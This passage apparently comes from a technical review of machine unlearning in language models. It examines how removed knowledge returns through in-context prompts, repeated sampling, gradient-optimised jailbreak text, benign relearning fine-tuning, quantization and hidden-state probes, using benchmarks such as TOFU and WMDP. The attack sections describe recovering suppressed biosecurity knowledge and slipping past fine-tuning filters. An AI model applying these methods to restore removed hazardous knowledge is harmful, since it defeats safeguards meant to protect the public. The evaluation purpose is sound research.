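*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "ununlearning" for the return of forgotten knowledge through the prompt. Language models can learn from text in their prompts, so a user can supply what the developer removed, and the model will then behave as if it had known it all along. This is true even after exact unlearning. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to keep a model from using certain knowledge will also need to filter content.

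Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the unlearning. It wasn't a failure in Vogt's case, because the insurer already had the information and the model revealed nothing from her letter. A biosecurity expert would consider it one, because a user who pastes in the relevant papers and gets useful help is dangerous even if the model was never trained on them.

To find out whether a prompt recovered something from the weights, the developer can give the same prompt to a retrained model. If the unlearned model names the right month in 40% of its answers and the retrained model in 5%, the prompt alone can't explain the difference. If both are right 40% of the time, the correct answers aren't evidence that the unlearned model retains anything from the letter. A retrained model rarely exists for pretraining data, so the developer can instead use a model that never knew the facts,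 such as one whose developer filtered the subject out of the training data. However, two models trained separately may also differ in how well they reason. The developer can also repeat the prompts with invented patients. If the model produces a fitting date for them just as often, it is probably taking the date from the hints.

### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmarks have the model choose the most likely next word at every step, so it always gives the same answer to the same prompt. A deployed model usually chooses at random according to the probabilities, and a forgotten answer that is never the most likely one can still turn up occasionally. If each answer independently leaks the secret with probability $p$, the chance of at least one leak in $k$ answers is

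$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With a 2% chance per answer, the secret comes out with a probability of 87% over 100 answers.

But repeated sampling also gives a model that never saw the secret more chances to guess it. If a retrained model picks Vogt's starting date at random from 120 months, there is a 57% chance that the right month appears at least once in 100 answers. The insurer also has to recognise the right month among the others. At a 2% leak rate, it would appear about twice. If the other answers were picked at random from the remaining months, about six wrong months would appear three times or more. Repeated sampling is much more useful to an attacker who can check each answer, as with a password.

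Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured this kind of leakage. They score each answer and take the expected value of the highest score among $k$ answers:

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k}S_j\Big]$$

If $S_j$ is 1 for an answer that leaks and 0 otherwise, leak@k is the chance of at least one leak. To estimate it precisely, they generate 200 answers to each question. If $c$ of them leak, the estimate is

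$$1-\binom{200-c}{k}\Big/\binom{200}{k}$$

With four leaking answers among the 200, a random selection of ten contains at least one of them 18.7% of the time.

The table gives their TOFU results for a Llama model with a billion weights. A separate language model judged whether each answer implied the correct one.

| Model | Questions leaked in 1 answer | Questions leaked in 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
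| Original | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Retrained | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| RULE, their own method | 0.1% | 4.1% |

The retrained model's results make Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to make a model forget much less certain. That model never saw the invented authors, yet it "leaked" 62.2% of the answers over 128 attempts, presumably because many are easy to guess. NPO leaked 74.5%, about 12 percentage points more than the retrained model. BLUR-NPO is below the retrained model in both columns.

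One of their questions, about a news article, asks which bus route will replace route 666. The retrained model produced the correct answer, 669, at least once in 64 attempts, which is not surprising because 669 is close to 666. Another question asks for the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date. The retrained model never produced the right name in 128 attempts, but the NPO model did under one sampling setting. The name is therefore much better evidence of a residual trace than the route number.

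RULE repeatedly samples the model during unlearning, collects the answers that leak and adds them to the forget set. The resulting model leaks almost nothing and does as well as the others on retained questions. That would be excellent for removing dangerous knowledge, but for a deletion request it looks like over-unlearning, because the model avoids answers that a model with no knowledge of the authors would often guess by chance.

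The results also show that the simple formula doesn't always work with an average leak rate. If every question had the same 20.6% chance of leaking from the NPO model, 128 answers would expose nearly all of them. They exposed only 74.5%, so some questions must leak readily and others hardly ever. Likewise, an average leak rate of 2% could mean that one question in fifty leaks every time and the rest never do, in which case asking again would reveal nothing new.

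Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. When Reisizadeh and colleagues let the model sample only from the most likely next words, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with the number of answers sampled, but it grew quickly when they allowed unlikely words. They explain that once the model happens to produce the first word of a forgotten answer, the rest can follow with high probability. A company that hosts its model can limit sampling to likely words, but someone who has the weights can remove that limit.

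### Optimised inputs

An attacker who has the model's weights can also compute a prompt. A search program uses the model's gradients to find changes to the text that make a desired answer more likely, and repeats this until it finds a string that works, which is often meaningless to a human reader. Earlier studies had reported that such searches fail against RMU. Łucki and colleagues argue that the standard search works poorly with the noise RMU adds to the activations, and *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) similarly suggests that manipulating a model's representations makes its gradients uninformative to an attacker. A search may therefore fail even if a working prompt exists.

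Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to look for text that stops the model from recognising the dangerous subject. They optimised the text on only six questions and placed it before all the others. The next table gives accuracy on the 1,273 biology questions, along with the results of their other attacks, which involve inspecting the model's internals or changing the model.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
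|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Removing a small set of weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Removing one direction from the activations at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on five texts from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

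The optimised text recovered 70% of the accuracy removed by RMU, 47% of that removed by NPO and 58% of that removed by refusal training. RMU offered less protection than refusal training against this attack, and no more when the attackers removed directions or fine-tuned the model. However, it made answers much harder to read from the intermediate layers.

No retrained model exists for comparison, but one is hardly needed here. A short text optimised on six questions can't contain the answers to more than 1,200 others, and a 24-point increase across so many questions is far too large to be chance, so the knowledge must have been in the weights. The same reasoning applies to Jang and colleagues' filler text against ELM. The two studies' results on RMU also agree more than they may seem to, because Jang and colleagues tried only ordinary rewording and never used the model's gradients to search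 for a prompt.

NPO was the most resistant to the optimised text, and Łucki and colleagues see this as a sign that it removes knowledge more deeply. It also damaged the model more, lowering its MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, compared with 57.1% for RMU, so some of the questions may have become harder for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

The attack can raise a model's test score without giving the attacker a useful assistant. RMU makes the model produce gibberish on dangerous subjects, and the texts that recovered the most accuracy did not always restore its ability to hold a conversation. Other texts did, but the model's answers were often wrong and overconfident. In this experiment, the attack also required access to the model's weights, so it is much more of a threat to openly released models.

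No developer can try every prompt, and an unlearning method may resist one kind of attack but fail against another. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) therefore scores a model by its accuracy under the most successful of several jailbreaks. This is a better test than an average, which many weak attacks could lower. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to be higher than a typical one, so a comparison model has to be tested with the same attacks.

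### Multiple choice or free answers

Whether a model seems to have forgotten something can depend on the form of answer a test requires. Lynch and colleagues wrote 1,239 Harry Potter trivia questions with GPT-4's help and gave them to the Who's Harry Potter model, whose Familiarity score had fallen by 77%. The model did nearly as well as the original Llama-2 when it chose between two answers, and slightly better when it wrote short answers that GPT-4 marked. Eldan and Russinovich had trained it to avoid the novels' special vocabulary, which raises the Familiarity score but isn't needed to choose between two answers.

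*OBLIVIATE* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly small effect with its own questions. The Who's Harry Potter method lowered accuracy from 37.6% to 33.9% with four options, and from 62.1% to 56.3% with two. These drops removed 29% and 48% of the original model's margin over guessing. That margin was small, so neither test had much knowledge to measure. In the same comparison, gradient ascent lowered four-option accuracy to 26.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the model collapsed, as it usually does with that method. Its MMLU score fell to 26.9%, and its answers got the lowest fluency score of all.

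Reisizadeh and colleagues found that a model unlearned with NPO scored 26% on WMDP however many answers they sampled. When they added a fifth option for "I don't know", the model chose it in over 90% of cases. When they asked for free answers without options, it wrote gibberish. A model unlearned with RMU did leak knowledge in free answers when sampling was more random. They also found a response that chose the wrong option but revealed the relevant knowledge in its explanation. A multiple-choice score would count that knowledge as forgotten.

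*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argues for testing both forgotten and retained knowledge with open-ended questions as well as multiple choice. Multiple-choice tests of retained knowledge can miss the damage that methods like NPO do to a model's writing. They can also give misleading results about forgotten knowledge for methods that teach a model to reject questions.

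When a model answers in its own words, researchers have to decide which answers count as leaks. A wrong answer in a full sentence can share most of its words with the correct one, and Reisizadeh and colleagues found that measures of word overlap and similarity in meaning gave such answers high scores. They preferred to ask a second model whether the answer implied the correct one. For news questions, where the correct answer is often a single name or number, they used word overlap.

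Multiple-choice questions are almost useless for detecting leftover knowledge once an attacker can try repeatedly. A model that picks one of four options at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, so its score would rise with more samples even if it knew nothing. When the model has to write its own answer, a random guess rarely produces a full name or an exact date, so a correct answer is much more likely to have come from the forgotten text.

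## Recovering forgotten material by fine-tuning

A relearning attack fine-tunes an unlearned model on a small set of texts that don't contain the forgotten content. Unlike a jailbreak, it changes the model's weights. Researchers have used this method to restore most of a model's accuracy on facts that unlearning had seemed to remove. Adapting or compressing an unlearned model for ordinary use can also restore forgotten material by accident.

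### Relearning or learning afresh

If the insurer fine-tunes the company's model on Hanne Vogt's own letter, the model will soon answer "March 2019". Any other model fine-tuned on the letter would do the same, so the answer is no evidence that unlearning left a trace behind. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out this problem in the earlier study by Lynch and colleagues, who fine-tuned on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked some questions that those books answer.

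Some researchers instead measure how quickly a model relearns the forget set. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that nobody knows what speed would count as suspicious, and that some methods slow fine-tuning without removing any information. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, use reinforcement learning to train a model until a classifier no longer traces its answers to the people who asked for deletion. They report that fine-tuning on the forget set does not rapidly restore the knowledge. Interpreting this result requires knowing how quickly a model retrained without the forget set learns the same data.

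Suppose the company has unlearned the letters about Vogt and 99 other patients. The insurer fine-tunes the model on a few dozen letters about other people and periodically asks it in which month each of the 100 patients began treatment. The company does the same with a retrained model and with a model that never saw any clinic's letters. The table gives invented figures for the share of months each model got right.

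| Fine-tuning steps | Unlearned model | Retrained model | Model that never saw a clinic letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| 10 | 18% | 4% | 1% |
| 20 | 41% | 5% | 2% |
| 40 | 47% | 5% | 3% |
| 80 | 38% | 4% | 3% |

The model that never saw a clinic letter improves slightly because the fine-tuning letters teach it to answer with a month and show it which months are common. The retrained model does a little better because it can also draw on the retained letters. Neither improvement is relearning. After 40 steps, the unlearned model answers correctly for 47 patients and the retrained model for about 5, so roughly 42 correct answers depend on what remains of the deleted letters. By 80 steps, the unlearned model has started to overfit and repeats months from the fine-tuning letters, so an auditor who tested it only then would underestimate how much remains.

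An unlearned model's score before fine-tuning can also mislead. On TOFU, Lu and colleagues measured how much of the correct answer's wording appears in a Llama-2 model's answers. On questions about the forgotten authors, the original model scored 0.91, the retrained model 0.38, and a model unlearned with gradient ascent 0.00. If fine-tuning raised the unlearned model's score to 0.38, it might only have repaired the model's ability to write sentences.

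### Names missing from the fine-tuning data

Hu and colleagues kept the answers out of the fine-tuning data by removing every text that contained a chosen name. In their TOFU experiment, they trained the small language model Phi-1.5 on the invented authors, then used gradient ascent to make it unlearn ten of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers that mentioned only one book by each of these ten, and asked it for the titles of their other books.

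One of the authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". The unlearned model completed the list of his books with "Tensor Law" followed by nonsense. After 30 steps of fine-tuning on data that never mentioned "Le Petit Sultan", it produced that title exactly. After 48 steps it produced "Promise by the River Algiers", apparently because it had overfitted to the one title in the fine-tuning data.

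The attack recovered over 70% of the tested names when Hu and colleagues had stopped unlearning after a few steps, but recovery became harder as they unlearned for longer. With 30 steps of unlearning, the success rate was 40% after 30 steps of fine-tuning and 20% after 60. As a control, they ran the same fine-tuning on a copy of Phi-1.5 that had never been trained on text about the authors, and it recovered nothing. This is strong evidence that the titles came from the unlearned model's weights, since nobody could guess "Le Petit Sultan" from the other book. The percentages are rough because the test covered only ten authors.

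In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter novels and related texts, unlearned them with Eldan and Russinovich's method, and then fine-tuned the model on one of the books with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. The attack again succeeded over 70% of the time after shallow unlearning. But all ten test questions had the same answer, Hermione Granger, so a model that had merely begun to favour her name would have scored well. Llama-2 had also almost certainly learned the name in pretraining. The result suggests that unlearning had hidden the name, but it can't show whether the recovered knowledge came from the novels used in fine-tuning.

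The copyright test is more convincing. Hu and colleagues made a Llama-2 model memorise eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, unlearned them, and fine-tuned the model on general facts that GPT-4 had written about the main characters. They then gave it the first half of each of 15 passages. The model reproduced clearly more of the original wording than before the attack, especially after unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO, and completed at least one passage word for word. The general facts don't teach a model these sentences, since a control model that had not memorised the paragraphs scored 0.145 on overlap with the original wording before fine-tuning on the same facts and 0.141 afterwards.

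### Public articles and dangerous knowledge

An attacker may not have access to any of the forget set. For WMDP, Hu and colleagues therefore built the fine-tuning set from general background on the forgotten subjects, which GPT-4 wrote using public articles. In a second check, a language model removed passages that answered the test questions. The researchers then asked 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10.

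The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. The table shows the scores of models unlearned with LoRA, a low-compute form of training that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | Score after fine-tuning on background texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

Recovery was also strong when unlearning had changed all the weights. In one such case, gradient ascent had lowered the score to 1.27 and the attack raised it to 6.2.

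These scores overstate the evidence for recovered knowledge. The unlearned models often wrote gibberish, so any fine-tuning that restored fluent English would probably raise GPT-4's rating, whether or not the answers were correct. Hu and colleagues' multiple-choice test is better evidence. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the model scored 24.7%, about the same as guessing. Fine-tuning on background texts raised this to 47.8%, while fine-tuning on gibberish left it at 25.1%. German background texts raised it to 43.8%, so the attack does not need English wording.

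With RMU, multiple-choice accuracy fell from 51.8% to 30.9% after unlearning and returned to 48.1% after the attack. But the rating for free answers rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, and most replies were still a single repeated word. In a second attack, Hu and colleagues zeroed the layer that RMU had changed, then fine-tuned the model. This raised the rating to 4.84 but multiple-choice accuracy to only 40.3%. This attack requires knowing which layer to reset. Testing with only one question format would have given a misleading picture of both attacks.

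### Facts that nobody can infer

Background texts on a subject may help a model work out the answers, even if they don't state them. Deeb and Roger avoid this by choosing facts that are independent of one another. Knowing when one treaty was signed, for example, is no help in deciding whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. They describe removal as complete if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

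where $Y$ is the answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights, $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, and $I$ the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the WHO had been founded in 1949 instead, the unlearned weights would not differ in any predictable way.

Nobody can calculate this for a large network, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They unlearn all the facts in a set, fine-tune the model on four fifths of them, and test it on the last fifth. If unlearning has only suppressed answers about a whole class of facts, the fine-tuning should also restore answers about the last fifth, which it cannot do if the facts have been removed.

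Deeb and Roger ran the attack on Llama 3 8B with three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed, and categories from MMLU that share little information. Each attack used 628 multiple-choice questions for fine-tuning and 157 for testing. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU, and a third that trains the model on random wrong answers. They adjusted each method so that accuracy on other material fell by at most 5%.

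Their abstract says that the attack recovers 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. The paper's definition is slightly different:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}$$

Fine-tuning also gives the model practice with the question format, so the comparison is fairer if the original model gets the same practice. The rate was above 88% in all the paper's tests on pretrained facts.

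The 88% recovery rate overstates the share of forgotten facts that returned, because both accuracies include the 25% that guessing gives. Suppose the original model scores 60% after the fine-tuning. The unlearned model then scores 52.8%, and even complete removal would give a recovery rate of 42%. If we subtract the 25% from both scores, the attack has recovered 79% of the original model's margin over guessing. This is still most of what the model knew, which supports the conclusion that these methods mainly hide pretrained facts.

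Stronger unlearning did not help much. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the set of years until accuracy on other material fell to 25%, the level of random guessing, but accuracy on the forgotten years was still high after the attack.

The results differed for facts learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger invented names and birthdays, fine-tuned the model on them, and then applied the unlearning methods. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but it was below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers. They also took a model that had never learned the birthdays and fine-tuned it on four fifths of them. Its best accuracy on the rest was 31.2%. If the original model answers nearly every question correctly, that is a recovery rate just above 31%. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers may therefore have removed almost all of the birthdays, or at least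 hidden them from this attack.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes rather superficial changes, which unlearning can easily reverse, though they tested only one data set taught by fine-tuning. If they are right, benchmarks like TOFU make unlearning look more robust than it is, because experimenters teach the model the forget set shortly before removing it. Hu and colleagues did recover forgotten material on TOFU, but this doesn't contradict the hypothesis, since they recovered the most when unlearning had been brief.

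Deeb and Roger tested whether their attack could recover facts known to be in a model's weights. They taught a model a new set of birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and ran unlearning on the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the weights. Unlearning left accuracy at 35% on the birthdays it targeted and 82% on those the model was supposed to keep. The attack raised accuracy on the targeted birthdays to 83%. Deeb and Roger expect the attack to fail if an unlearning method hides each fact in a separate part of the model, because fine-tuning on one fact would then not help recover the others.

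They also attacked a model protected by RepNoise, a method designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as fine-tuning gave the original model. An evaluation that tries only one learning rate could easily have missed this. Łucki and colleagues' success with only five texts is further evidence that a little fine-tuning data can be enough.

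### Topic or sentence form?

Hu and colleagues attribute relearning to associations between pieces of text. Unlearning lowers the probability of each word given the words before it, but it may leave the link between two words intact. They tested this with a Llama-2 model trained on lists of first names that contained the pair "Anthony Mark". After unlearning, they fine-tuned the model on lists that stopped at "Anthony". When the original lists repeated the pair seven times, the longest fine-tuning run brought back "Anthony Mark" every time. The success rate was 23% with three repetitions and zero with one.

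On this account, fine-tuning would recover the most when the data was about the same topic as the forgotten content. BLUR, a benchmark that several of the same researchers published in 2025, seemed to confirm this. It compares closely related texts, loosely related texts and unrelated filler, and fine-tuning on the closely related texts recovered the most.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in how BLUR compares fine-tuning texts. BLUR trains for one pass over each set of texts, so the larger sets give the model more training steps. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single measurement can miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best result, most of the advantage of closely related texts disappeared. On Harry Potter questions, even "Lorem ipsum" filler recovered about as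 much as text about Harry Potter.

They propose that the form of the sentences matters more than the topic. To measure how similar two texts $s_1$ and $s_2$ are on the surface, they use

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other and $|s|$ is the length of a text. "Treatment began in March" becomes "Treatment began in May" with three changes. The longer sentence has 24 characters, so the similarity is 0.875, although the two may concern different patients.

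The main experiment used a Llama-2 model that had unlearned ten TOFU authors. The test asked for an author's full name, given a birthplace and date of birth. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same ten authors. The other also asked for full names, but of authors the model was meant to remember. Average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second.

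For all three unlearning methods (gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB), fine-tuning on name questions about other people recovered more forgotten names than fine-tuning on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the same authors recovered nothing, however long the fine-tuning lasted, while the name questions brought the names back within a few steps. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than the other methods, but the name questions restored them completely.

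This result is more striking because the set about the same authors contained their full names. A typical entry asked where a named author was born and gave the city. The set therefore wasn't strictly benign and should have had an unfair advantage. Fine-tuning on it still failed to recover the forgotten material, so having the right facts in the fine-tuning data is not enough.

It is less clear whether sentence form is the decisive factor. The successful set matched the test's wording, but it also trained the model on the same task, naming a person from a few biographical details. Counting character changes can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of task. The benchmark texts provide even weaker evidence. For Harry Potter, the closely related, loosely related and filler texts had similarity scores of 0.189, 0.177 and 0.182, which differ too little to explain much. The idea that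 form matters does fit Deeb and Roger's results, in which training on questions about unrelated subjects recovered forgotten facts when those questions shared the test's multiple-choice format.

Different measurements may explain why the filler succeeded while Hu and colleagues' gibberish did not improve multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP. Yoon and colleagues scored how closely the wording of an answer matched the original model's, and this score can rise merely because a model starts to write normal sentences again.

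### A remedy based on paraphrase

Yoon and colleagues looked at which words unlearning suppresses. Every answer in the name test starts with nearly the same phrase, "The full name of the fictitious author born in", and ends with the name. They compared the average loss on these two parts:

$$\text{loss ratio}=\frac{L_{\text{template}}}{L_{\text{keyword}}}$$

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the methods suppressed the standard phrase more than the name. Fine-tuning on similar sentences restores the model's ability to produce the phrase, and the model can then produce the name after it. Yoon and colleagues' gradient measurements also fit this account.

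The remedy is to have GPT-4o rewrite the forget questions in many forms before unlearning. Unlearning then has no standard phrase to suppress, so it has to act on the names themselves. The average similarity between the forget questions and the attacker's name questions fell from 0.45 to 0.22, and the loss ratio settled near 1. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the varied questions, the same attack recovered no names.

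The model also kept more of its other knowledge, probably because it needed fewer unlearning steps. Its answers about the retained authors scored 0.41 for overlap with the correct wording, compared with 0.10 for the almost useless model produced when the questions were not varied. Lu and colleagues' original Llama-2 model scored 0.90 on TOFU's retained authors. The two studies trained their models differently, so the comparison is rough, but the model unlearned with paraphrased questions has probably still lost a lot. The main test also used an attack that relies on uniform wording, so an attacker who varied the fine-tuning questions might do better.

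### An account based on training dynamics

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, suggest why forgotten answers can return so quickly. Their theory mainly concerns models trained to behave safely, but they also apply it to unlearning. Let $\pi^-$ be the probability that the model's answer reveals the forgotten content and $\pi^+$ the probability that it doesn't. In simplified form, one fine-tuning step changes the average of $\pi^+$ over a set of prompts, called $S$, by an amount that depends on

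$$\Delta S\;\propto\;\pi^+\pi^-\left(F_{\text{rebound}}+F_{\text{drive}}\right),\qquad F_{\text{drive}}=(\tilde\pi^+-\tilde\pi^-)^\top K\,p$$

$\tilde\pi^+$ is the model's next-word probabilities within the answers that don't reveal the forgotten content, and $\tilde\pi^-$ is the same within the answers that do. $p$ is the next-word probabilities from the fine-tuning data, which the model is trained towards, and $K$ measures how strongly training on one text changes the model's output on another. If the fine-tuning data have more in common with the revealing answers than with the others, the driving term is negative and the forgotten content becomes more likely. The rebound term depends on the model's current state and tends to undo earlier training.

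Unlearning can make $\pi^-$ very small and leave $\tilde\pi^-$ unchanged. Suppose the unlearned model names a starting month for Vogt in only 1% of its answers, but 90% of those correctly name March 2019. The right month then appears in 0.9% of all answers, which an ordinary test would hardly detect. Suppose fine-tuning on other patients' letters then makes the model name a month half the time. If 90% of those answers still name March 2019, the right month now appears in 45% of all answers. A retrained model might also name a month half the time after this fine-tuning, but if it chose among 120 months at random, it would be right in only 0.4% of answers.

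The formula also fits Hu and colleagues' finding that deeper unlearning slows recovery. Lowering $\pi^-$ from 1% to 0.01% reduces the factor $\pi^+\pi^-$ from about 0.01 to about 0.0001, so the same forces would have a hundredth of the effect at first.

Huang and colleagues call this a "candidate" explanation, and they did not test it on unlearned models. They trained models towards safe behaviour, misaligned behaviour or a positive or negative tone, reversed the training, and then repeated the original training. Models that had received more of the original training returned to the trained behaviour faster than models that had received less, even when both had the same score just before the repetition. Safety training on answers that all followed one template was also easier to undo than training on varied answers. This is consistent with Yoon and colleagues' finding that models trained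 to refuse are much more vulnerable to relearning than unlearned models.

The theory covers methods that change word probabilities, such as gradient ascent and NPO, but not methods like RMU that work on activations. It also covers only knowledge acquired in fine-tuning, because it assumes that $K$ keeps a fairly stable structure, which Huang and colleagues do not expect in pretraining. These are serious gaps, since Deeb and Roger recovered pretrained facts most consistently and RMU was vulnerable in all their tests. Huang and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the theory holds at industrial scale.

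### Recovery that nobody intended

A hospital with no interest in Hanne Vogt might download an unlearned model and fine-tune it to write discharge summaries, which have much the same form as the clinic's letters. If Yoon and colleagues are right about sentence form, this ordinary use could restore details from letters that the hospital never saw. Their recovery with "Lorem ipsum" suggests that the data may not need a similar form, though for the reason given above, that result may partly reflect the model writing more normally. Hu and colleagues' list experiment supports a more cautious estimate. Fine-tuning on gibberish recovered the forgotten pair of names in 9% of tests, compared with 20% for women's names and 100% for English text ending in "Anthony".

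Forgotten content can also return without any training. Developers often quantize a model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. With four bits, each weight can take only 16 values. Suppose these run from −0.08 to 0.07 in steps of 0.01, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0335. Both values round to 0.03, so quantization erases the change. If this happens to most weights, the quantized model is almost the same as a quantized copy of the original model. With eight bits, the steps over the same range are about 0.0006, so most of the change survives.

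*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that quantizing an unlearned model can restore forgotten knowledge. For methods that also try to preserve utility, unlearned models retained an average of 21% of the forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after four-bit quantization. These methods make only small changes to the weights to protect everything else, and rounding removes small changes. The paper proposes using a larger learning rate, but only on the parts of the model most closely connected with the forget set. A larger change is more likely to survive rounding, but it can also do more damage if the method selects the wrong parts.

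### Who can carry out the attack

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, and the attack needs little computation. Yoon and colleagues used nine training steps of 16 examples each for their WMDP tests. They also found that LoRA, which needs far less memory than training all the weights, restored forgotten content faster than full fine-tuning. Even without any real letters from the clinic, the insurer could write letters about invented patients in the usual form, fine-tune the model on those, and then ask about Vogt. Once the weights are public, the company can't monitor fine-tuning or withdraw the copies.

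An attacker can fine-tune a hosted model only if the provider offers fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues include this case in their threat model because a customer can upload a data set and query the fine-tuned model without seeing the weights.

The provider can inspect the uploaded data, but benign relearning is hard to catch this way. A filter could reject a data set that mentions Vogt or a dangerous virus, but ordinary letters about invented patients contain nothing obviously suspicious. Yoon and colleagues warn that refusing to fine-tune on such data would also turn away legitimate customers. Hu and colleagues suggest filtering users' questions to the fine-tuned model, since their attack involves asking for the forgotten content directly. An attacker could respond by combining fine-tuning with a jailbreak, which Hu and colleagues did not test.

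## Traces found inside the model

Membership inference, jailbreaks and relearning attacks all test a model through its outputs. Anyone with the weights can also examine the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. If Hanne Vogt's treatment date is still present in those numbers, it could explain several leaks at once. It might slightly change the probability of her letter, a jailbreak might bring it to the output, and fine-tuning might restore the model's earlier way of producing it. But a signal inside the model can also mislead, because researchers often have to train a second program to read it, and that program may get the answer from somewhere else.

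### Reading the layers

Each layer of the model outputs a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary.

The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to an earlier layer, which shows what the model would output if it stopped there. It needs no training, but it works only if the earlier layer represents the answer in the same form as the final layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states, for instance to choose between the four options of a test question. It can adapt to the form a layer uses, but it works only for the task it was trained on.

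The logit lens can miss knowledge that is still in the model. Łucki and colleagues recovered almost nothing with it from an RMU model, but fine-tuning the same model on five texts restored nearly all the lost accuracy. The lens decodes hidden states, which contain only what the weights compute for a particular prompt. RMU replaces that result with noise at one layer, so the layers above may hold nothing readable, even though the weights can still produce the answer once fine-tuning removes the noise.

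### A decoder for every layer

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), the group behind leak@k, built a stronger probe that generates whole answers. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, they gave each layer its own copy of the unlearned model's output matrix. They trained each copy on 80% of the questions and answers in the forget set, left the rest of the model unchanged, and tested the copy on the other 20%.

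One question about a news article was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. A Llama-2 model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28, three layers before the last, produced the correct answer, 2005. The probe also produced the correct year for two models unlearned with variants of NPO.

Hidden states generally leaked more than outputs on all three benchmarks. On TOFU, this was true of almost every method. On the news articles, probes at several layers recovered much of the original wording from models whose outputs reproduced almost none of it, while answers to factual questions leaked mainly from the final layers. On WMDP, gradient difference, NPO and a simplified NPO scored almost zero on free-form answers, but probes still extracted dangerous content.

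RMU did worst on WMDP under this test, although it had the lowest multiple-choice score of the methods compared (31.2%, against 42.5% for NPO). It had also done well against the linear probes in the original WMDP study by Li and colleagues. A linear probe that chooses among four options can fail even if a hidden state contains enough information to write an answer.

Reisizadeh and colleagues explain how outputs can hide what a hidden state contains. Suppose the answer determines how far the hidden state $R$ lies along some direction $v$. The model's scores are $WR+b$, where $W$ is the output matrix. If $Wv$ has the same value for every token, moving along $v$ raises all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but a probe can still measure the position along $v$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest amount by which the entries of $Wv$ differ from the best common value, and $\mu_S$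 the average position for answer $S$. Under their assumptions, the information about the answer in the output token $Z$, given the prompt $C$, satisfies

$$I(S;Z\mid C)\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

They also derive a lower bound on the information about the answer in the hidden state, and this bound doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. This shows that suppression without erasure is possible, but the two bounds aren't directly comparable because only the output bound holds the prompt fixed. In an ordinary network the prompt determines the hidden state, so with the prompt fixed, the hidden state would add no information about the answer. Some of the information in the hidden-state bound may therefore come from the prompt, which can make an answer likely for any model.

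The experiments leave a similar doubt because they have no retrained model for comparison. The probes were trained on other answers from the forget set, so part of the gap between their results and the models' own outputs may come from learning the style of the answers or the most common ones. The news test also had only 20 questions left for evaluation. The probes measure whether an answer can be recovered, but not how well hidden states distinguish a forgotten record from one the model never saw, which is what a membership attacker would want to know.

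### Training against the probe

The repair that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, PARS, adds the probes to the unlearning objective:

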